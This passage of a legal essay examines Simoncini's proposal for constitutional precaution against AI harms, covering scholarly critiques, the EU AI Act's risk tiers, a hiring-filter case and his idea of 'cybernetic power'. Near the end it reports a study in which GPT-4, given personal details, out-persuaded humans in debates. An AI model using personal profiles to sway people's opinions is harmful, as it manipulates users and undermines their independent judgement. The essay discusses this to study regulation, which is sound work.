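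The best reply is that Simoncini states the weak form of the precautionary principle, which Sunstein regards as unobjectionable, and limits his doctrine to violations that are hard or impossible to remedy. If a court can lift a restriction next year but nobody can undo the violation, there is good reason to wait. This argument holds only when the delay itself does no permanent harm. A patient's death while regulators examine a diagnostic program is also irreversible, and Simoncini gives no method for weighing that loss against a threat to someone's privacy.

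Crisci makes a similar point about government in *Lo sviluppo della I.A. da parte della pubblica amministrazione* ("The Development of AI by the Public Administration", 2025). He warns that an "excess of precaution" would keep public authorities from developing expertise in AI, so that they would depend on large private companies and in effect hand over public power to them. The objection is awkward for Simoncini, who also worries about the power of those who own the machines. But it applies to broad prohibitions, and Simoncini does not propose to keep AI out of government. Crisci cites Simoncini's work only on the opacity of algorithms.

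Adrian Vermeule, another American legal scholar, attacked "precautionary constitutionalism" in *The Constitution of Risk* (2014). By this he meant designing constitutions to guard against the worst abuses of state power, which is different from Simoncini's idea. For example, some eighteenth-century Americans opposed a standing army because a tyrant might use it against the people. Their opponents replied that a country without an army risked invasion, which could also end its liberty. Vermeule concluded that constitution-makers should weigh all the political risks together, and that it is sometimes better to correct abuses afterwards than to prevent them regardless of the other risks this creates. Simoncini does not cite him in 2019.

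The argument still applies to Simoncini's doctrine, because a body with the power to stop technologies before release could abuse it. It might suppress a messaging service that protects dissidents, or write rules so expensive to follow that only the largest companies can comply. Simoncini can fairly answer that irreparable harm cannot be corrected after release. But the danger of abuse remains, and its seriousness depends on which institution decides and whether a court can review its decisions.

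### Acting early with little knowledge

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that both supports and challenges Simoncini's argument. While a technology is new, society can easily change it but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, companies and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Simoncini agrees that late control often fails. But if knowledge lags as far behind technology as he says, legislators who act at the design stage may not know what to prohibit.

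Collingridge's own answer was to prefer technologies that people can correct easily when they turn out to be harmful. Constitutional precaution could take this form by requiring a public authority to keep enough trained staff to work without the algorithm, store the data needed to reopen past decisions, and sign only contracts that it can end quickly. These rules would reduce the number of irreparable mistakes without requiring anyone to predict the particular harm.

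Zuddas would divide the task between prevention and precaution by type of risk. Developers already know that biased data and badly chosen variables can cause discrimination, so he assigns those problems to prevention. He reserves precaution for what a machine-learning system may later do by itself, and wants limits on its autonomous evolution. This usefully corrects Simoncini's emphasis on design, because a system that passes every test before release may still learn to discriminate afterward.

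Crisci's alternative is "safe innovation", a principle he takes from the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. It relies on sandboxes, controlled environments in which developers test a system under official supervision. He suggests that a public authority could run an algorithm alongside its ordinary procedure, let officials make the legally valid decision, and compare the two results. This would produce evidence before anyone's rights depended on the system. But Crisci admits that a sandbox cannot reveal every long-term fault, and that the experimental result might influence officials. That influence is another example of the algorithm's practical force, so officials should decide before they see the result.

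### Disputed harms

Environmental regulators can usually agree on what counts as poisoning, even when they disagree about the dose, but people often disagree about what counts as harm to a right. More research would not have settled the dispute over COMPAS, for example, because it could not show which definition of fairness the law should protect. In *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* (2025), Amodio describes AI as a test case for decisions in which the facts are uncertain and the values are in dispute. She draws on an approach that calls for "extended peer communities", in which people other than official experts, including those affected by a decision, help judge the evidence. That could make the process fairer, but the participants might still disagree.

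Crisci sees a related problem with proportionality. To judge whether a measure is proportionate, an authority must compare it with a definite aim, but under deep uncertainty the authority may have only general values such as equality. He proposes a threshold of "acceptable damage", which a system meets if it is no more likely than a human official to discriminate unintentionally. Zuddas makes the same comparison but adds that discrimination by machines may be worse when nobody can trace its cause.

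The threshold is practical, but it fits poorly with fundamental rights. Crisci describes it as deciding what a few people can be made to sacrifice to improve the welfare of many, and constitutions guarantee rights partly to prevent such trades. An algorithm could also match the average human error rate while concentrating all its errors on one minority.

Simoncini's best defence is that protecting rights does not always require agreement about fairness. People who disagree about error rates can still agree that defendants should be able to understand and challenge a score, and engineers can design a system to allow this from the start. Environmental precaution also involves value judgments about how much risk to accept.

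This defence works well for procedural safeguards such as explanations, records and appeals, but less well for rules that would settle which distribution of errors is lawful. Citizens reasonably disagree on that question, and a rule above ordinary legislation would take the decision away from the parliaments they elect.

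## 2020 to 2026: risk-based regulation and Simoncini's later versions of the idea

In several texts after 2019, Simoncini argued, without using the word "precaution", that the law should protect rights early. Meanwhile, the EU regulated AI differently, by sorting its uses by risk. Simoncini returned to the precautionary principle by name in 2026.

### Early protection without the word

In *Amministrazione digitale algoritmica. Il quadro costituzionale* ("Algorithmic Digital Administration: The Constitutional Framework", 2020), Simoncini returns to the Italian school cases. He distinguishes digital administration, in which officials use computers to write, store or send their decisions, from algorithmic administration, in which a system determines the decision. For the latter he proposes a "constitutional rule of technology", a set of principles that adapts the rule of law to automated decisions.

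The chapter does not invoke the precautionary principle, and Simoncini calls a total ban anachronistic. But he objects that where the GDPR allows fully automated decisions, people can ask for human intervention only after the system has decided, if they can ask at all. As in 2019, he wants protection that ranks above legislation.

In 2019 Simoncini wanted that protection to come from supranational rules, but in 2020 he relies largely on the Italian Constitution to limit what he calls the "mercantile approach" of European law. He argues that neither consent, nor a contract, nor even a special statute could legalise an administrative decision taken entirely by an algorithm. The GDPR accepts all three as grounds for such decisions. The conflict over statutes is limited, because the GDPR permits member states to authorise these decisions but does not oblige them to.

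The most precautionary rule in the chapter comes from France. In June 2018 the Conseil constitutionnel, the French constitutional court, accepted that a public authority may leave a decision entirely to an algorithm, but only if it controls the system and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case. An authority that cannot explain a self-learning system therefore may not let it decide alone, even if nobody has shown that the system does harm. This rule comes closer to reversing the burden of proof than anything in Simoncini's 2019 article, though it concerns only whether the authority can explain the system.

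In *Fundamental Rights and the Rule of Law in the Algorithmic Society*, Simoncini and Longo (2021) wrote that once a technology has appeared, it is "often too late for the legal system to intervene". They repeated the proposals for hybrid constitutional law and protection by education, but left out the precautionary principle and the demand for supranational rules.

Simoncini's later versions add a new argument. Constitutions first limited the force of kings and later the power of legislatures, both of which restrict people from outside, but digital technology can direct people from inside. Someone who asks a system to decide has agreed to its influence, and someone who relies on a search result feels no coercion. This suggests a reason for early protection that does not depend on scientific uncertainty, because courts usually act only when someone complains, and people rarely complain about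 an interference they accepted or never noticed.

In October 2022, Simoncini spoke about the language of AI at the annual conference of Italy's association of constitutional lawyers. In her summary of the session, *La lingua del diritto* ("The Language of Law"), Salazar (2023) doubts that algorithmic tools can do much to make legislation clearer. She argues that laws are often obscure on purpose, because the parties could agree only on words that each can read differently. Simoncini later made a similar complaint about the AI Act.

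### How the AI Act sorts systems

The EU adopted the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, in June 2024. It is the main European example of risk-based regulation, which sets duties according to estimated risk. The Act assigns most AI systems to a tier according to what people use them for:

- **Prohibited practices** include certain forms of social scoring and, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, systems that infer emotions at work or school.
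- **High-risk systems** include those used in recruitment, credit scoring, policing and the courts, as well as safety components of regulated products. Suppliers must manage the risks, check the training data, document the system and make human oversight possible before they sell it.
- **Systems with transparency duties** include chatbots, whose users must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine.
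- **All other systems** carry almost no new duties.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and the most powerful of these carry extra duties.

The prohibitions took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus package to delay them until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

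Under the Act's transitional rules, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly, although public authorities face a final deadline. Companies that release their systems while the design duties are delayed may therefore avoid those duties for years. Simoncini warned about this kind of late intervention in 2019.

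### Simoncini's verdict on the Act

In *AI Act e digital constitutionalism* (2025), Simoncini asks whether the AI Act belongs to digital constitutionalism, the effort to limit digital power through constitutional principles. He counts the Act as part of Europe's constitutional order because it will affect fundamental freedoms, but he classes it as risk-based rather than rights-based. Its legal basis is Article 114 TFEU, the treaty's internal-market clause, and it regulates AI much as the EU regulates industrial products.

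Simoncini finds several constitutional elements in the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which he considers weaker than the GDPR's rule against fully automated decisions. Article 13 requires suppliers to make these systems sufficiently transparent to the organisations that use them. This falls short of the general right to an understandable explanation that he has defended. The Act also requires public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. He thinks these assessments could work but would burden small firms.

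Simoncini calls Article 10, on data quality, potentially revolutionary because it moves attention from the algorithm to the data. He says it allows only representative, reliable and unbiased datasets, but the text is less strict. It requires data to be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete, so a supplier can comply with imperfect data.

He criticizes the Act's complexity and its compromises. It takes up 144 pages of the Official Journal, overlaps with half a dozen other digital laws, and by his estimate involves hundreds of institutions. It also leaves many key choices to later legislation or to technical standards bodies. He compares some of these provisions to what the German jurist Carl Schmitt called a dilatory compromise, in which politicians who cannot agree adopt a rule that postpones the decision. This is a serious weakness for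 constitutional precaution, because a standards committee may decide how much protection a right receives.

Simoncini therefore calls for simpler rules, to strengthen rights and not to deregulate. He expects companies to evade the rules or leave the European market if compliance costs too much. This brings back the concern for cost that his 2019 definition of constitutional precaution left out. His test can also be used to judge the Digital Omnibus. Removing a duplicate report makes compliance easier without weakening a right, but postponing a safeguard leaves people without it in the meantime.

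In the same article he regrets that the Act does not prohibit artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as systems able to perform any intellectual task a human can. He equates AGI with "agentic" AI. He also reports, without citing evidence, a growing global consensus that it should be banned or at least put under a moratorium because nobody can effectively control such systems.

Equating agentic AI with AGI is a mistake. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, for example by searching files, writing code and testing it, and it need not match humans at everything. By late 2026 companies use such agents widely, above all to write software, so a moratorium on "agentic" AI would stop existing products as well as the development of AGI. The reasoning behind the remark is still precautionary, even though the word is absent. If a ban lasts until effective controls exist,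 someone, probably the developer, has to show that they exist. This is much closer to strong precaution than his 2019 article, but it is a single sentence about one kind of AI.

### Why precaution faded from digital law

Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, argue that EU digital law has moved away from the precautionary principle. They examine the GDPR, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, and the AI Act. None of these laws formally invokes the principle, but Vargas and De Gregorio see traces of it in the AI Act's prohibitions and its technical threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models.

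They describe three changes. First, private companies now make many of the assessments that public authorities used to make with the help of scientists. In digital law, companies largely define their own risk assessments, and regulators depend on what the companies disclose. Drug companies also produce their own trial data, but the European Medicines Agency examines the data before a drug goes on sale. Second, harms such as discrimination and disinformation are harder to measure than pollution. Third, the usual response to a risk is to monitor and correct the system rather than keep it off the market.

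Vargas and De Gregorio conclude that constitutional values have taken over the role that science played in older risk regulation. This is compatible with Simoncini's claim that the AI Act is not rights-based. They are describing the harms that companies must assess, which include violations of rights, while he is describing the Act's purpose and structure, which are those of a product-safety law. A law can require companies to assess risks to rights while giving the people affected few rights to enforce.

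Vargas and De Gregorio's account also helps to explain why Simoncini's doctrine is unusual. European legislators brought fundamental rights into risk regulation but left out much of the precautionary principle, whereas Simoncini wants to combine fundamental rights with precaution. Vargas and De Gregorio admit that the present approach may allow significant interference with rights before anyone can enforce the rules. They also list a shift in the burden of proof among the features of precaution. That is too broad for EU law, where the Commission left the burden of proof to be decided case by case.

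### A hiring filter under three sets of rules

Suppose a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants and rejects the bottom half before anyone reads their applications. Within minutes, the software rejects a woman who took two years off to care for a child. She suspects that it marks down career breaks, which women take more often than men.

Under the GDPR, she can act only after the rejection. The retailer should have assessed the data protection risks before using the filter and must be able to show that it handles her data lawfully. She can demand an explanation of how the filter used her data. If the retailer replies that a manager made the decision, she has to show that the manager drew strongly on the ranking. To get compensation, she must prove a breach, damage and a causal link between them, and the retailer escapes liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible.

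Under EU equality law, if she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the retailer must prove that there was none. But those facts are usually in other people's applications. In *Meister* (C-415/10), the Court of Justice held in 2012 that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything may count against the employer.

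Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the supplier must test the filter, examine its data for bias and document the results before selling it. The supplier checks its own compliance, so no outside body has to approve a recruitment tool, though an authority may demand the documents later. The retailer must assign people to oversee the filter and tell applicants that it uses one, and the woman can ask what role the filter played in her rejection. As an ordinary private employer, the retailer does not have to assess the filter's impact on fundamental rights.

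Simoncini does not work out how constitutional precaution would apply to such a case, so the answer has to be inferred. On a modest reading, a rule above ordinary legislation would require the supplier to design the filter so that people can understand and challenge each ranking. Legislators could not postpone that basic duty by amending a regulation. On a stronger reading, the supplier would also have to prove before the sale that the filter does not discriminate. It might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the career break and compare the rankings. If the results were inconclusive, the filter would stay off the market. Simoncini's texts support the modest reading but do not settle whether he would accept the stronger one.

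In 2022 the Commission proposed another way to help people like this applicant, an AI Liability Directive under which courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would make easier. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

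The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, contains similar tools. It treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data. Discrimination alone does not qualify, so the woman could not rely on the directive unless she had also suffered one of these harms.

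### Cybernetic power

*The Constitutional Dimension of AI* (Simoncini, 2026), an article for Maryland Law Review Online, develops the idea of power that works from inside. Simoncini calls it cybernetic power, the ability to govern human behaviour by controlling flows of information. The name comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Wiener took the word from the Greek for a ship's pilot, which is also the origin of "govern".

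Simoncini distinguishes three ways this power affects freedom. The first two, decision-making and persuasion, correspond to the direct and indirect forms he described in 2019. In a new example of decision-making, a bank manager needs a superior's permission to depart from a credit score, so the bank itself has turned the algorithm's practical force into a rule.

He argues that, because of persuasion, protecting freedom of expression is no longer enough, and people must also be free to form their own thoughts. The third is cognition, which involves devices that connect directly to the brain. He distinguishes implants that restore a lost ability from those that enhance a healthy brain, and fears that enhancement may make it impossible to tell whether the person or the device made a decision.

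Simoncini's main evidence that AI can persuade people is an experiment with 900 participants, reported in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) by Salvi and colleagues. He says that GPT-4 was "65% superior" to a human when it was given basic personal information. The researchers assigned each participant to debate either a person or GPT-4 on a proposition about which people held weak, moderate or strong opinions. Some of the opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age, gender and education. The researchers measured how much participants agreed with the proposition before and after the debate.

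GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the debate pairs in which the two were not equally persuasive. Two equally good debaters would each be more persuasive in 50% of such pairs. Salvi and colleagues also express the result as an 81.2% increase in the odds of higher agreement after the debate, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 26.0% to 160.7%. When GPT-4 had no personal details, they found no statistically significant difference between it and humans.

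Simoncini suggests that political power is shifting from a monopoly of force to a monopoly of persuasion. The study supports a narrower claim, because it measured opinions immediately after short debates, not lasting beliefs or votes. Its results are still evidence of the risk, and they suggest a precaution developers could take, which is to design chatbots not to use personal profiles in political conversations.

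Simoncini repeats that protection must come before the technology, because after it has spread "it is too late to effectively regulate". His own examples suggest that this is too strong, and that late intervention can help even when it is disruptive and incomplete. He describes the DSA as a binding response to online disinformation, yet the EU adopted it long after the large platforms had spread. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election after a disinformation campaign on social media. The annulment allowed the country to vote again, although no court can restore the opinions that voters held before the campaign.

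He again proposes hybrid constitutional law and protection by education. In 2019 he called education the only possible route, but he now says it cannot replace other forms of legal protection. He thinks engineers should learn to treat principles such as transparency and non-discrimination as tests of a good technical solution, alongside physical and mathematical limits, and lawyers should learn how the systems work.

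The Maryland article does not name a precautionary doctrine. The word "precautionary" appears only in the titles of books Simoncini cites in the footnotes. He does not explain the omission, but he may have avoided the term because many American constitutional lawyers know "precautionary constitutionalism" as the name of the approach Vermeule attacked.

Simoncini's other 2026 article, *Potere cibernetico e futuro del diritto costituzionale*, explicitly refers to the precautionary principle. According to the abstract, he sets out the same three forms of power and examines the tensions in EU regulation between rights, economic competitiveness and digital sovereignty. He then reinterprets the principle to require protecting fundamental rights at the design stage, and connects it directly with hybrid constitutional law. The abstract does not mention the burden of proof.
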